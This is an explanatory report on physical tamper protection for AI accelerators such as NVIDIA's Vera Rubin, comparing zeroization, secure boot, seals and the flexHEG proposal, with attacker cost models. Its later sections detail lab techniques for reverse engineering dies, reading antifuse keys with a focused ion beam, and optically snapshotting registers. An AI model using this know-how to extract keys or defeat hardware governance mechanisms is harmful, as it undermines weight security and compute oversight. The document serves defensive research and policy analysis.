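# Physical tamper response for AI accelerators, compared with zeroization, secure boot and tamper-evident enclosures

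## AI accelerators, their secrets and the ways to guard them

Tamper response is the action a device takes immediately and automatically when it senses physical interference. Banks have long relied on it to protect their cryptographic keys, which they keep in sealed modules that erase the keys if someone opens the case. Researchers now propose something similar for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Accelerators include data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and the term also covers the chip's memory and package.

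AI companies want to stop rivals and spies from copying the models that run on AI accelerators. Governments are also asking whether the chips could enforce rules on what people compute with them. In that case, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who could work on it unobserved in a laboratory for months.

### From the die to the rack

Such an attacker would face hardware like the Vera Rubin NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack from the chip designer NVIDIA. It is shaped like a large refrigerator and contains 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that NVIDIA now ships more than a thousand Vera Rubin racks a month.

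The two dies at the centre of each GPU are the slices of silicon that do its arithmetic. Taiwan's TSMC makes them on its 3-nanometre process and fits 336 billion transistors onto the pair, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Each die is about as large as a chip-printing machine can expose in one shot. An attacker who wants to extract a key or switch off a check has to find it on these dies. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that tiny features, many layers of metal wiring and dense packaging make the search harder, but that the same complexity helps anyone who wants to hide a malicious circuit from the defender.

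Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies and hold the model while it runs. Together they store 288 gigabytes and can send the dies 22 terabytes a second. The dies and memory share one package, so the wires between them don't run across the circuit board. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied the security features of an older NVIDIA GPU, the H100. They excluded from their threat model attacks that open the package and probe its wiring or its HBM, arguing that such attacks are difficult and have a high chance of ruining the silicon. That risk deters an attacker who has only one chip, but an attacker with a warehouse full of them can practise on some first.

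Hardware outside the chip package is easier to reach. Two GPUs and a CPU share a board, and an attacker can probe the signals that cross the board without opening a package. Each tray holds two of these boards along with power, cooling and network hardware. The tray has no internal cables or hoses, and NVIDIA says it takes about five minutes to assemble, compared with more than an hour and a half for the previous generation, Blackwell. This design helps technicians, but it presumably also makes theft easier. The rack holds eighteen of these trays, plus trays of switch chips that let all 72 GPUs work as a single accelerator. Water at 45 °C cools the rack.

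The protective boundary, or secure enclosure, can surround one chip, a tray, a rack or even a whole data centre, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) observe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need not fit tightly around a particular chip. But one successful break-in exposes many accelerators, and more of the parts inside will eventually need repair, even though the enclosure should stay shut for security.

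### What the attacker may be after

The most obvious secret on an AI accelerator is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Companies can encrypt weights on disk and in transit, but the GPU needs them unencrypted to compute. NVIDIA's confidential computing is a set of hardware features that shield a customer's code and data from the machine's operator. On the H100, it restricts who can read the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but does not encrypt the contents, so the weights there are still exposed.

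Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, says that Blackwell's HBM is unencrypted too. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell's B100 has memory encryption, though no B100 in that mode was available for its tests. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA lists encryption on the links between processors and to other devices, but not on the HBM.

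The usual explanation for leaving HBM unencrypted is speed. *CloakLM* calls the overhead prohibitive, because the chip reads its weights on every pass through the model. Petrie and Aarne made a rough estimate for the H100. Encryption and authentication take about 75 operations per byte, the memory moves about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second, and the chip can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second:

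(3 × 10¹² × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11%

Eleven per cent of the chip's capacity is a lot to give up, but "prohibitive" seems too strong if the figure is roughly right. The figure leaves out the added delay, which may be the harder problem. Even with encryption, the dies would have to decrypt the weights before using them, so the plaintext would still exist, but in a place that is harder for an attacker to reach.

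Device keys are a smaller target, but their theft has wider consequences. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on the H100, and according to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor on the chip can read it. Other keys in the chip's hierarchy are used for attestation, where the device signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. An attacker who copies the signing key can produce such statements on any computer. A remote customer or inspector might then trust an accelerator that is running different software or does not exist.

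An accelerator may also contain logic that enforces rules on its use. In one licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, a meter on the chip counts the work done, a signed digital licence sets how much is allowed, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Intel already sells access to some chip functions through licences. An attacker could defeat such a scheme by resetting the meter or bypassing the throttle, without reading any secrets. That attacker may be the chip's own user, whom most work on hardware security aims to protect from outsiders.

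The chip's design is also valuable to competitors and to attackers looking for a weakness they can exploit in other chips of the same model. No command can erase the design, because it consists of the chip's transistors and wires.

An accelerator's computing power is also valuable. Someone who buys accelerators smuggled past export controls may not care about the previous owner's models or keys. A chip with every secret wiped is still very useful to that buyer if it runs.

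### Resisting, recording, sensing, acting

Engineers tend to regard "tamper-proof" as an aspiration. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat it. Four other aims are more modest. Tamper resistance makes interference slower, riskier or more expensive. Tamper evidence leaves a trace that an inspector can find afterwards. Tamper detection means sensing the interference as it happens, and tamper response means acting on it.

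A commercial product can combine all four methods. The nShield Solo XC is a hardware security module, which stores and uses cryptographic keys. Entrust's *Physical Security*, the manufacturer's guide, describes an epoxy coating that obstructs intruders and shows any damage they cause. Sensors detect abnormal temperature or voltage, a weak battery and sensor faults. If a sensor trips, the module erases its unprotected secrets, stops working and flashes SOS in Morse code. The owner can restart the module if the cause was harmless, but must destroy it if the cause can't be found.

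None of this is easy to apply to an AI accelerator. Much of the research concers smart cards and small controllers, but an accelerator draws hundreds of watts or more, and its enclosure has to release that heat while keeping probes out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the unsolved problems.

Four practical defences follow from these aims.

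Secure boot controls which firmware, the low-level code that runs the device, may start. On the H100, a trusted circuit in the die checks that NVIDIA has signed the firmware, and other hardware then blocks changes to it until the next reset (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). This stops an owner from simply installing a version without the rules. Secure boot does not detect drilling or probing, and on a chip without countermeasures, a precisely timed disturbance of the supply voltage can make the signature check accept firmware it should reject.

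Tamper-evident seals show that someone has opened an enclosure. They can be cheap and need no battery. Entrust tells owners of another of its modules to check for cuts and tears in a holographic label and for a lid that no longer sits flush. A seal does not respond during a break-in, so it is useful only if someone inspects it later and the intruder cannot replace it with a convincing copy.

Zeroization erases keys and other secrets beyond recovery. A key is short, so a device can wipe it quickly, which makes any data it encrypted unreadable wherever that data is stored. Erasure needs power. If someone removes the Solo XC's battery, the module can respond only when mains power returns, and if its security processor never starts, the secrets remain. Keys stored in fuses are also harder to erase. Gu and colleagues describe the H100's identity key as immutable, so an ordinary erase command would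 not remove the most important secret on a chip built that way.

Permanent disablement stops an accelerator from ever computing again, whether through electrical damage, blown fuses or physical destruction. It is the only one of these defences that takes the computing power away from an attacker who already has the chip. The owner of an Entrust module can recover from a false trigger, which is a response set off when no one has tampered, but the owner of a disabled accelerator has to buy another. Even a low rate of false triggers would therefore be expensive in a cluster of thousands of chips.

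### The flexHEG proposal

Tamper response entered the debate on AI chips largely through a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, developed it from a concept by their co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple, with a commission from the British research agency ARIA. The proposal addresses mistrust between states. Each might accept limits on AI development if it could check that the others were keeping to them, but none wants foreign inspectors reading its code, and there may be no third party they all trust.

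The proposal puts a second, simpler chip, called a guarantee processor, between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can monitor the data and instructions going in and out. It checks them against a claim or a rule and signs the result. For instance, it could certify that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computation without disclosing the exact amount. Guarantee processors on many accelerators could pool their records to cover a large run. If the parties want enforcement, the processor can also block work that breaks the rules. It could also disable the accelerator if its owner skips a firmware update, due perhaps every three months. The design would be open source so that suspicious governments could look for back doors.

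These protections do little if the owner can remove the guarantee processor from the circuit. The plan therefore places both chips and the memory inside a secure enclosure that detects intrusion. If the enclosure is breached, it wipes the secrets, including the key that signs certificates, and optionally blows many microscopic fuses on the accelerator to disable it permanently. The sensing and response circuits are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Governments would be unwilling to fill their data centres with chips that a rival could destroy over the network.

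Timing is a weak point of flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they roughly estimated that building it into new accelerators and waiting for these to replace the old ones in frontier AI work would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts. This is why they were interested in enclosures and processors that a third party could add to existing hardware.

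Whether the enclosure must disable the accelerator depends on the kind of promise it protects. For claims about past use, Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient. An inspector who finds a damaged enclosure stops trusting that chip's certificates, so the owner can't cheat unnoticed. A promise about future use needs more protection because the owner may one day decide to break it openly, as a state does when it withdraws from a treaty. Tamper evidence won't deter such an owner, so the accelerator has to stop working before anyone can remove the rule that limits its use.

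The theft of a single accelerator shows the same differences on a small scale. Suppose a thief takes one from a rack to a well-equipped laboratory. The HBM loses its contents on the way, since it needs power to keep them. If secure boot is the only defence, the accelerator still works but accepts only the manufacturer's firmware, and its keys are still inside for anyone able to extract them. A tamper-evident seal doesn't help here, because no inspector will see that it is torn. Zeroization removes the keys, so the chip can no longer pass for the original device or decrypt data meant for it, but it may still compute if it can start without them. Permanent disablement stops the chip from computing, but a laboratory with enough time can still photograph its 336 billion transistors.

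## Who attacks, and how many chips they must break

The choice of a physical defence depends less on an attacker's money and skill than on whether they mind being detected and whether they need to break one chip or thousands. The theft of one accelerator would hardly affect an arms-control treaty, but it could be a disaster for the company whose model was running on it.

A covert adversary cheats only if detection is unlikely. For example, a company that could lose its licence has to worry about a scratched lid. An overt adversary, such as a government that has just announced its withdrawal from a treaty, doesn't mind being seen and can saw the enclosure open. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a US think tank, adds a milder "minimally adversarial" setting. It also warns that chip makers don't typically design their commercial security features to withstand a well-funded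 attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains that the number of chips an attacker must break depends on the aim. A developer would have to compromise a large number of accelerators to train a forbidden model. A few might be enough to run or fine-tune a model in a forbidden way, and one may be enough to extract a powerful model from the protected hardware.

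*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) puts "a large number" at 10,000 chips, or about 139 Vera Rubin racks. It proposes chips that stop working without regular authorisation, with the goal of preventing the unauthorised use of that many or more. This threshold may be too high. According to Petrie and Aarne, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, but the Chinese company DeepSeek needed only 2,048 of the weaker H800s for its V3 model. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), so the number of chips an attacker must break is likely to fall.

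### Companies, states and thieves

In an appendix to their flexHEG report, Petrie and Aarne describe four scenarios in which quite different people try to defeat the same hardware.

Under domestic oversight, a regulator limits what AI companies may do, and the companies are covert adversaries that might cheat. Any employee who knows about tampering might report it, so a company would probably tell only a few. Larger groups can still keep a secret for a while, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the changes that let the company's cars pass emissions tests. If inspectors visit at random, a company can alter only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost, unless the alterations are very hard to spot. Exploiting a firmware flaw suits it better than physical tampering, because it can deny having done so on purpose.

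In treaty verification, the potential cheat is a state. It would still act covertly, since an open violation leaves nothing to verify. But it can assign hundreds of specialists to the attack, and its intelligence services already do secret technical work. It may also have helped to design the hardware. Petrie and Aarne imagine a government steering the enclosure towards a design vulnerable to one particular laser attack, a weakness the other parties would struggle to rule out.

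In treaty enforcement, a state may attack the chips openly, with thousands of experts and no inspectors to hide from. Scale still constrains it, because to escape a limit on its computing it may have to modify thousands or millions of accelerators. A technique that takes weeks of delicate work on each chip is therefore of little use.

In the last scenario, the owner of the accelerators wants the protection to work, and outsiders or rogue employees want to steal the model's weights. Petrie and Aarne say that a single compromised device could be enough, but that depends on how the operator runs the model. The 288 gigabytes of memory on a Vera Rubin GPU hold at most 576 billion parameters at four bits each, so a larger model has to be spread over several GPUs. The thief then needs several chips, or a key that decrypts the whole model. The thief prefers to stay undetected only until the weights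 have been copied out, so finding a broken seal a week later is too late to prevent the theft.

### In transit, on the black market and under repair

Someone who intercepts a shipment can steal the accelerators or alter them and send them on. Altering them is useful only if the customer doesn't notice, and it must be done within a delay the customer will accept, probably days rather than months. Altering one chip may be enough, for instance if it will later handle a valuable model. Aarne and Petrie want manufacturers to ship devices in tamper-evident packaging. They also want each customer to receive a random selection, so that an attacker who has altered a batch can't arrange to buy it.

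Smugglers and their customers need large numbers of chips. CNAS reported in January 2024 that AI chip smuggling was already happening. The buyers hide the purchase carefully, but they don't need to hide signs of tampering once the chips are in a country that inspectors can't enter. They therefore act as overt adversaries when they attack a physical defence. So would a government that seized a foreign company's data centre on its territory, which would give it thousands of accelerators at once, some perhaps still running the company's models.

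Maintenance staff can reach the accelerators without breaking in. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and the company traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Many such faults need a technician, and Petrie and Aarne worry that repairs could disguise tampering. An insider could also declare a working accelerator dead and take it home. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a trusted facility destroy failed devices and that each device log when it is switched on and off, so that its owner would have to explain any gap.

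The two questions sort these attackers as follows:

| Attacker | Would a trace on the chip deter them? | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI company evading domestic rules | Yes | A few to thousands, depending on the rule |
| State cheating on a treaty | Yes | Thousands for training, fewer for other violations |
| State openly leaving a treaty | No | Thousands to millions |
| Thief after model weights | Only until the copy is out | One or a few |
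| Interceptor altering a shipment | Yes | One or a few |
| Buyer of smuggled chips, or state that seizes them | No | Thousands |
| Insider doing maintenance | Yes | One or a few |

### The SL5 adversary

The most detailed description of an attacker trying to steal model weights comes from an industry task force's preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security Level 5, or SL5, means protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. The draft describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and with infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

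An attacker might put all that effort into one accelerator. The draft makes remote theft harder by physically limiting how fast data can leave the isolated "weight enclaves" where accelerators handle a company's most capable models. If the limit works, stealing the hardware becomes more attractive by comparison.

The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. One of these, SR-9, is for organisations to have a tamper protection programme. For accelerators in weight enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues extend it beyond the security processor that guards the keys to every place where confidential data exists in plaintext. If the HBM is unencrypted, that includes most of the package. They leave the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment and mention zeroization as a possible response, but they don't ask for permanent disablement. Omitting it is reasonable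 if the weights are the target, since a thief with $1 billion can buy computing power elsewhere.

SR-9 alone can't protect against every attacker of this size. A related control, SR-9(1), calls for chip makers to also protect the design and manufacturing stages, because a back door inserted there would bypass every later defence. The draft's defences against insiders are deep background checks and a two-person rule in the most sensitive areas.

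### What unlimited time costs

The hardware blog bunnie studios argues that only erasing a secret when the chip senses tampering can ultimately protect a secret stored permanently on a chip from someone who can inspect the silicon directly. Even with unlimited time, though, such an attacker has to buy equipment and replace ruined chips, and one who needs thousands of chips has to pay for both many times over.

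A simple model makes the cost explicit. Let F be the cost of developing the attack, m the cost of each attempt, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and V the value of a chip lost when one fails. To get N working chips, the attacker needs N/p attempts on average, of which N(1 − p)/p fail. So:

expected cost = F + Nm/p + NV(1 − p)/p

The last term is the cost added by a destructive response. Without that response, the attacker could try again on the same chip and would pay only for the extra work. In practice, clumsy attackers ruin some chips even without it, so they would bear part of that cost anyway. The formula excludes the price of the N chips that end up working, as if the attacker already owned them.

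Suppose that F is $10 million, m is $20,000 and V is $30,000. These figures are illustrative, not measurements.

| Working chips wanted | Success rate | Failed chips can be reused | Every failure destroys a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $10.04 million | $10.07 million |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | $410 million | $710 million |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | $2.01 billion | $4.71 billion |

For a single chip, destruction adds $30,000 to a $10 million bill, which will deter nobody. Destruction helps there when the chip is the only one with a particular key, a case the model leaves out because it treats all chips as interchangeable. If a failed attempt erases the key, a thief gets only one attempt, and the chance of success is p, whatever the budget.

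The extra cost can determine whether an attacker can afford to break 10,000 chips. The main opponent in Petrie's threat model is a secret non-state project with $1 billion, which is also the upper limit in the SL5 draft. That budget is enough only when p is above about 39% if every failure destroys a chip, but a p of 20% is enough if failed chips can be reused.

Reducing p helps the defender more than raising the cost of failure. With these figures, the lost chips add at most one and a half times the cost of the attempts, because that is the ratio of V to m. Petrie's design is therefore meant to reduce p. It scatters thousands of small circuits across the die, each of which checks for authorisation separately and blocks some essential operation without it. Suppose an attacker has to alter 1,000 of them, gets each one right 99.9% of the time, and ruins the chip with any mistake. The attack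 then succeeds 37% of the time. With 10,000 circuits to alter, it succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts.

Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable attackers. That is probably right for attackers who only want cheap computing. At a 50% success rate, each unlocked chip costs $70,000 before development costs, more than twice what the chip is worth, and the attack breaks even only when the success rate passes about 83%. But a state that believes its security depends on AI could pay $710 million, and perhaps even $4.7 billion. Ansari would accept hardware on which a state's tampering leaves detectable evidence, but that standard works only against states that want to keep their tampering secret.

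The formula leaves out a problem for covert attackers, who must account for dead accelerators when inspectors come. At a success rate of 0.5, a state that unlocks 10,000 accelerators also ends up with 10,000 dead ones.

Time matters only because accelerators become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that a generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. If each attempt occupies a workstation for a day, 20,000 attempts in three years need about 18 workstations running every day. At a success rate of 0.1, the attacker needs about 91, and a state could run either number.

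### Cheaper ways in

The model uses a constant success rate, but attackers improve with practice. Suppose the rate is 0.1 for the first 100 working chips and 0.9 for the other 9,900. The total cost falls from $4.7 billion to about $310 million, even if every failure still destroys a chip. Attackers can also practise on broken or obsolete accelerators before risking good ones, which is another reason to control what happens to failed devices. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design from chip to chip, so that a successful technique works on only a fraction of them. Attackers would then have to pay to develop and learn a new technique for each design, or attack only the most common one.

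A secret shared by all devices is much worse for the defender, because an attacker then needs to succeed only once, and the cost of breaking 10,000 chips drops to about $10 million. Petrie and Aarne describe how this could happen with an enclosure that holds the key to the accelerator's firmware. Opening the enclosure destroys the key, so the chip can't start. But if every accelerator runs the same firmware, an attacker needs only one readable copy, which a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak. Petrie recommends giving each circuit its own secret or, better, storing only a public key on the chip. An attacker gains nothing by reading the public key, because it can check authorisations but can't create them. Attackers would then target the private key that creates authorisations, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to use it together, with different keys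 for different batches of chips.

A software flaw can make the physical defences irrelevant. An attacker might take one accelerator apart, read its firmware, find a mistake and exploit it on every other accelerator without opening them. The cost per chip is then close to zero. The manufacturer can release a patch, but a state that has left the treaty won't install it willingly. A back door added during manufacture has the same effect across a whole production run, and Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips.

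Even the meaning of p is uncertain, since a value of 0.5 could mean that a technique works on half the chips or that it has an even chance of working on all of them. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second an attacker learns after a few inexpensive trials whether the technique works on every chip or on none. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but say that the extra cost for each further device is difficult to estimate.

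## How a laboratory images, reads and alters a chip

Once past the enclosure, an attacker may want to copy the chip's design, read its secrets or change its circuit. Every accelerator of one model has the same layout, so a laboratory needs to recover the design only once and can destroy a few chips in the process. That work belongs to F, the development cost in the formula above. Keys usually differ from chip to chip, and a change to the circuit affects only the chip being altered, which has to work afterwards.

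### Recovering the design

In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) review 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and describe how laboratories usually recover a chip's circuit diagram. The laboratory removes the package and often cuts through one chip to see how thick its layers are. It then strips another chip layer by layer and photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons over the surface and shows features too small for an optical microscope. Each image covers only a tiny area, so software stitches the images into a map of each layer and stacks the maps. Image recognition software then identifies the wires and transistors, and a program traces the connections to produce a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them.

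A netlist doesn't show what the circuit does. Analysts still have to find the gates that check a signature or hold a key, but they may not need much else. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (Vijayakumar, Patil and colleagues, 2019) ranks six goals of reverse engineers from easiest to hardest. The easiest is learning the dimensions and design rules of a manufacturing process. Finding the wires that carry sensitive data comes second, and recovering a layout complete enough to manufacture a copy comes last. A commercial firm offered the dimensions and design rules of an Intel 22-nanometre process for $16,000. The full set of equipment for stripping and imaging chips costs millions.

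Public research lags well behind the chips that AI companies use. Chip makers name each manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer processes with denser transistors. In their review, Karadağ and colleagues could compare the processes in 40 papers on recovering circuits from chips. Most covered processes from 180 to 28 nanometres, which date from 1999 to 2010. Only four covered the fin-shaped transistors that followed, which Vera Rubin's 3-nanometre dies use, and none covered the newest type, in which the gate surrounds the channel. The reviewers could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers in their review. The literature is therefore a poor guide to what a state laboratory can do, since such a laboratory keeps its tools and doesn't publish.

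A rough calculation suggests that the number of transistors would not prevent a laboratory from imaging a chip. If a Vera Rubin die measures 800 square millimetres, each pixel covers 5 by 5 nanometres and the microscope records 10 million pixels a second, one layer contains 32 trillion pixels and takes 37 days to image. Fifteen layers would take one microscope a year and a half, or ten microscopes about eight weeks.

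Errors are a bigger problem. Dust hides features, and uneven stripping leaves residue in one place and removes part of the next layer in another. If the software misreads one transistor in a million, the netlist of a die with 168 billion transistors will contain 168,000 errors. Karadağ and colleagues say that perfect results require several samples of the same chip and that people will still have to correct the software's output. However, a GPU repeats the same processing core many times. An attacker interested only in the security processor can also ignore most of the die, so the die's size protects the circuit that guards a key less than it protects the complete design.

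Packages with several dies take more work to prepare, because the attacker has to remove the lid and separate the processor dies from the memory stacks without cracking the parts of interest. The attacker can destroy the memory if only the processor's design matters. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that most published physical attacks on systems running language models used ordinary chips, but describes future attacks on multi-die systems as equally realistic.

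Designers can make the images misleading. Vijayakumar and colleagues describe camouflaged gates, which look like one kind of gate but work as another because of an almost invisible change, for example in the impurities that make silicon conduct. The attacker then recovers a netlist that doesn't match the real circuit. This helps against someone who has only the finished chip, but the factory has the whole layout, including the camouflage, so a state that can get the factory's files may not need to image the chip.

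X-rays could let a laboratory image a chip without stripping its layers. In ptychographic tomography, a detector records how a sample scatters an X-ray beam at many overlapping spots and from many angles, and a computer works out the sample's three-dimensional structure. In 2024, a team at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute published in *Nature* a map of part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip, at a resolution of 4 nanometres. According to the institute's *New X-ray world record*, the X-rays came from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron. Few attackers other than states could count on regular use of such a machine. Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that collecting the data took 40 hours, which could in theory fall to one hour.

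Even an hour per scan would be slow for a large die. The team recorded about 14,000 resolution elements a second. If each was a cube 4 nanometres wide, 40 hours covered about 130 cubic micrometres, or a cube 5 micrometres on a side. It would take 32 million such cubes, side by side, to cover a die of 800 square millimetres. Imaging them all would take about 146,000 years at the demonstrated speed and about 3,700 years at an hour each. The method can also require cutting the chip. In earlier work on a 110-nanometre chip, researchers first cut out a small cylinder for the X-rays to pass through. For now, X-rays are more useful for examining a small circuit that the attacker has already located.

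### Reading a stored key

A chip that has to remember a key without power needs a lasting physical difference between a 1 and a 0, and a laboratory can look for that difference. Many chips store keys in fuses, which the manufacturer or owner can set once. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, describe how hard each kind is to read:

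| Kind of fuse | What changes when it is set | What shows the change |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-cut link | A laser cuts a metal strip on the top layer | An optical microscope |
| Metal fuse | A current melts a thin wire | An electron microscope, or an optical one on old chips |
| Silicide fuse | A current pushes aside a metal compound on a silicon strip | An electron microscope |
| Modern antifuse | A high voltage breaks through an insulating film about a nanometre thick | A transmission electron microscope, or electrical measurement of each bit |

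Antifuses had a reputation as very secure because the break is too small to see with a scanning electron microscope. A transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of the chip, can show it, but a commercial laboratory quoted slightly over $3,000 per slice. Reading a 256-bit key that way would cost more than half a million dollars.

Zonenberg and colleagues at the security company IOActive found a much cheaper way to read antifuse memory. They used a focused ion beam, a machine that fires charged atoms at a tiny spot and can both remove material and make images. Parts of the chip that hold a positive charge look dark in the image. The beam deposits charge, which leaks away through a set antifuse but builds up where the insulating film is intact. The contacts above the cells therefore look light for a 1 and dark for a 0, so the laboratory doesn't need to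 see the break in the film.

Their target was the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller that Raspberry Pi, a British computer maker, launched in August 2024. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's antifuse memory. Nobody claimed the prize within a month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025 it announced four valid entries and paid each $20,000. All four needed physical access. The other three entries used faults, such as a brief disturbance of the supply voltage, to get past the chip's protections.

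After practising on blank devices, the IOActive team needed one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours with the ion beam. Working out where each bit lay took two test chips and about three days. A focused ion beam costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one for about $200 an hour, or around $400 with a trained operator, so five hours with the operator would cost about $2,000. The attack destroys the chip, but that hardly matters to someone who wants to decrypt stolen firmware or impersonate the device from another computer.

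The method reads memory cells in pairs, which is why Raspberry Pi says that IOActive "(almost)" demonstrated the extraction. Two neighbouring cells, a and b, share a contact, and the image shows a 1 if either of them is a 1. If b is part of an unused area and is still 0, the reading equals a, and Zonenberg and colleagues expect this to be common in real products. If b holds a bit of another random key, the reading reveals less about the key. On average, about 176 bits of uncertainty would remain in a 256-bit key, far too much to guess. The safest arrangement is to set b to the opposite of a, so that every pair reads as 1 whatever the key. Zonenberg and colleagues doubt that this defence will work for long, since they are looking for ways to read the two cells separately.

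The result weakens the case for relying on fuses to protect secrets in AI accelerators. The H100 limits which processor can read its fused identity key, but that limit applies only to requests from the chip's own circuits and would not stop an ion beam. The result may not transfer directly, though, because the RP2350 uses a 40-nanometre process and a particular antifuse design. Raspberry Pi said when it announced the results that IOActive had not yet tried other designs or processes, though the physical effect probably applies widely. Public experiments also tend to use chips that are easy to study. Zonenberg and colleagues, for example, wanted a cheap chip that didn't require a confidentiality agreement, which ruled out many smart-card chips.

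Newer types of memory may still be readable with different tools. Magnetic memory stores each bit in a layer deep within a stack of materials. According to *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025), this makes it hard to read without damage, but an attacker could remove the layers above or cut through the stack. Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers not to assume that any semiconductor memory is safe from extraction. They suggest encrypting stored secrets with a circuit hidden among millions of ordinary gates, so that an attacker must first find and understand that circuit.

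### Catching a key in use

Encrypting a stored key doesn't keep it hidden permanently, because the chip has to decrypt it before using it. A physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that produces a key from random manufacturing variations, leaves no stored key to read while the power is off, but the chip still recreates the key when it needs it. In both cases the chip then holds the key in registers, small memory cells beside the logic that does the calculation. Each bit in a register is a voltage on a few transistors, which an attacker can detect without touching the wires.

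Laboratories usually access a chip's circuits through its back. Most large processors are flip-chips, mounted face down so that their wiring connects directly to the package. Removing the cooler and lid exposes the bare silicon on the back, which infrared light can pass through. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) points out that an attacker may not need to polish a flip-chip before probing it.

In optical probing, infrared light passes through the silicon and reflects off the transistors. The voltage on a transistor slightly changes the reflection, so a detector can follow the signal at one point or map every place that switches at a chosen frequency. Photon-emission microscopy uses a very sensitive camera to detect the few photons that transistors themselves emit as they switch, which shows which parts of the chip are active. Both are standard tools for finding faults in new chips. Amini, Jatzkowski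 and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Study of E-beam and Optical Probing Approaches in Attacking the ICs*, say that an optical attack can go from first analysis to complete extraction within days.

Much of the public work concerns field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuit the customer can configure. An FPGA often loads its configuration from an encrypted file, so attackers want the key that decrypts it. Tajik and colleagues published an optical attack on this encryption in 2017. Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, made such attacks less laborious. They used laser images of chips with known keys to predict unknown keys on other chips of the same model, without first reconstructing the layout. Their targets included chips as advanced as 20 nanometres. An attacker with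 many identical accelerators could practise in the same way, provided some of them accept a key the attacker chooses.

Splitting the key into pieces is a common protection against someone who can watch only a few wires. The chip stores random shares instead of a key bit k:

k = s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ … ⊕ sₙ

Here ⊕ means addition without carrying, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Anyone who sees fewer than n shares learns nothing about k. The protection fails if an attacker sees all the shares at once, and *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) demonstrated a way to do this with a laser, imaging the state of every register in a single snapshot. Adding shares doesn't help much if the snapshot includes them all.

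Such a snapshot takes time, so the data must not change while it is taken. *Chypnosis* (2025) does this by lowering the supply voltage until the circuit stops switching but its registers keep their contents. The experiments used a commercial fault-analysis microscope and 28-nanometre FPGAs on development boards that gave direct access to the power supply. A locked accelerator inside an enclosure would be harder to attack this way.

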